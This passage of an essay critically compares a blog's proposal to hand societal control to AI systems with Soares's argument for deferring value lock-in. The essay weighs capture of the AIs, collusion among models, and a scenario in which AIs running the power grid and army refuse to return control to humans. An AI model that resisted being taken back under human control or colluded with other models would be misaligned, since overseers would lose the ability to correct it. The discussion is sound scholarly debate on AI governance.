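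Whoever chose the AIs could also unintentionally influence the verdict. The post illustrates a compromise between moral views with a parliament in which half the members are totalists, 30% hold person-affecting views and 20% hold critical-level views. No member represents the view that humanity has special value. The post also suggests that a compromise world might contain the largest possible number of happy digital minds. Someone with substantial credence in a human-centered view could reasonably object that the handoff would favor the impartial view before the AIs had begun to reflect.

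Capture is a more immediate danger. Companies and governments can retrain an AI in ways that are impossible with a human official, so whoever secretly controlled the AIs would control every institution that deferred to them. Bentham's Bulldog considers political rights for digital minds one of the more promising routes to a handoff, but such rights could increase this danger, because anyone able to create millions of loyal minds could gain millions of votes.

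Bentham's Bulldog proposes an international project to build the AIs, or a rule that leading models from several companies must agree on a plan before anyone acts on it, with outside investigators checking for collusion. Requiring agreement would make it harder for a single company to seize control. It would offer less protection against errors the models share, since developers train them on much of the same material. A powerful enough government might also be able to tamper with all of them.

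The handoff would also take control away from humans. Bentham's Bulldog compares it to representative democracy, in which citizens already leave most decisions to others. But citizens can vote their representatives out. The post recommends a legal procedure for taking back control if the handoff happens early, but such a procedure would do little if the AIs ran the power grid and the army and refused to comply. People might still have more freedom in their own lives under wise AIs than most have under governments today, but that would only partly satisfy someone who wants humanity to direct its own future.

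The post finally defends its position by appealing to the size of the stakes. If there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, better decisions might benefit billions of them for each human who lost a say. Here one theory outweighs its rivals because it puts more at stake, so the argument will not persuade anyone who already doubts that such numbers should decide the matter.

However, Bentham's Bulldog reasonably argues that human control is not automatically the reversible option, since humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. This responds to critics who say that humans should not hand over power until they are sure, because they could never take it back.

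Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, recommends a different order. He argues that whoever can end the period in which AI could destroy everyone should do that first, then pass the question of how to shape the universe to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth. They should commit to nothing lasting while under time pressure. He thinks it would be a tragedy for any modern society to fix its values permanently, just as it would have been for the Romans. Aligned AIs could do much of the thinking, and he would prefer a short reflection if that were enough.

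Soares's plan and the handoff both rule out locking in present values, and both use AIs to speed up moral inquiry. But Bentham's Bulldog thinks the more likely mistake is that humans will be too slow and too selfish to act on what they learn, while Soares thinks it is deciding in a hurry. Soares's plan has a capture problem too, because it may require a small group to gain enormous power and then give it up. He expects people competent enough to solve alignment to be willing to do that, but the correlation between competence and restraint may be too weak to rely on.

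A reader objected to Soares that no procedure for developing values is neutral. People's values can develop in many directions, and whoever designs the procedure has to decide which changes count as growth, including whether becoming less attached to one's own species is maturity or forgetting something important. Someone who is unsure between the two views cannot leave that question to the procedure, because she has to answer it, at least provisionally, to design the procedure.
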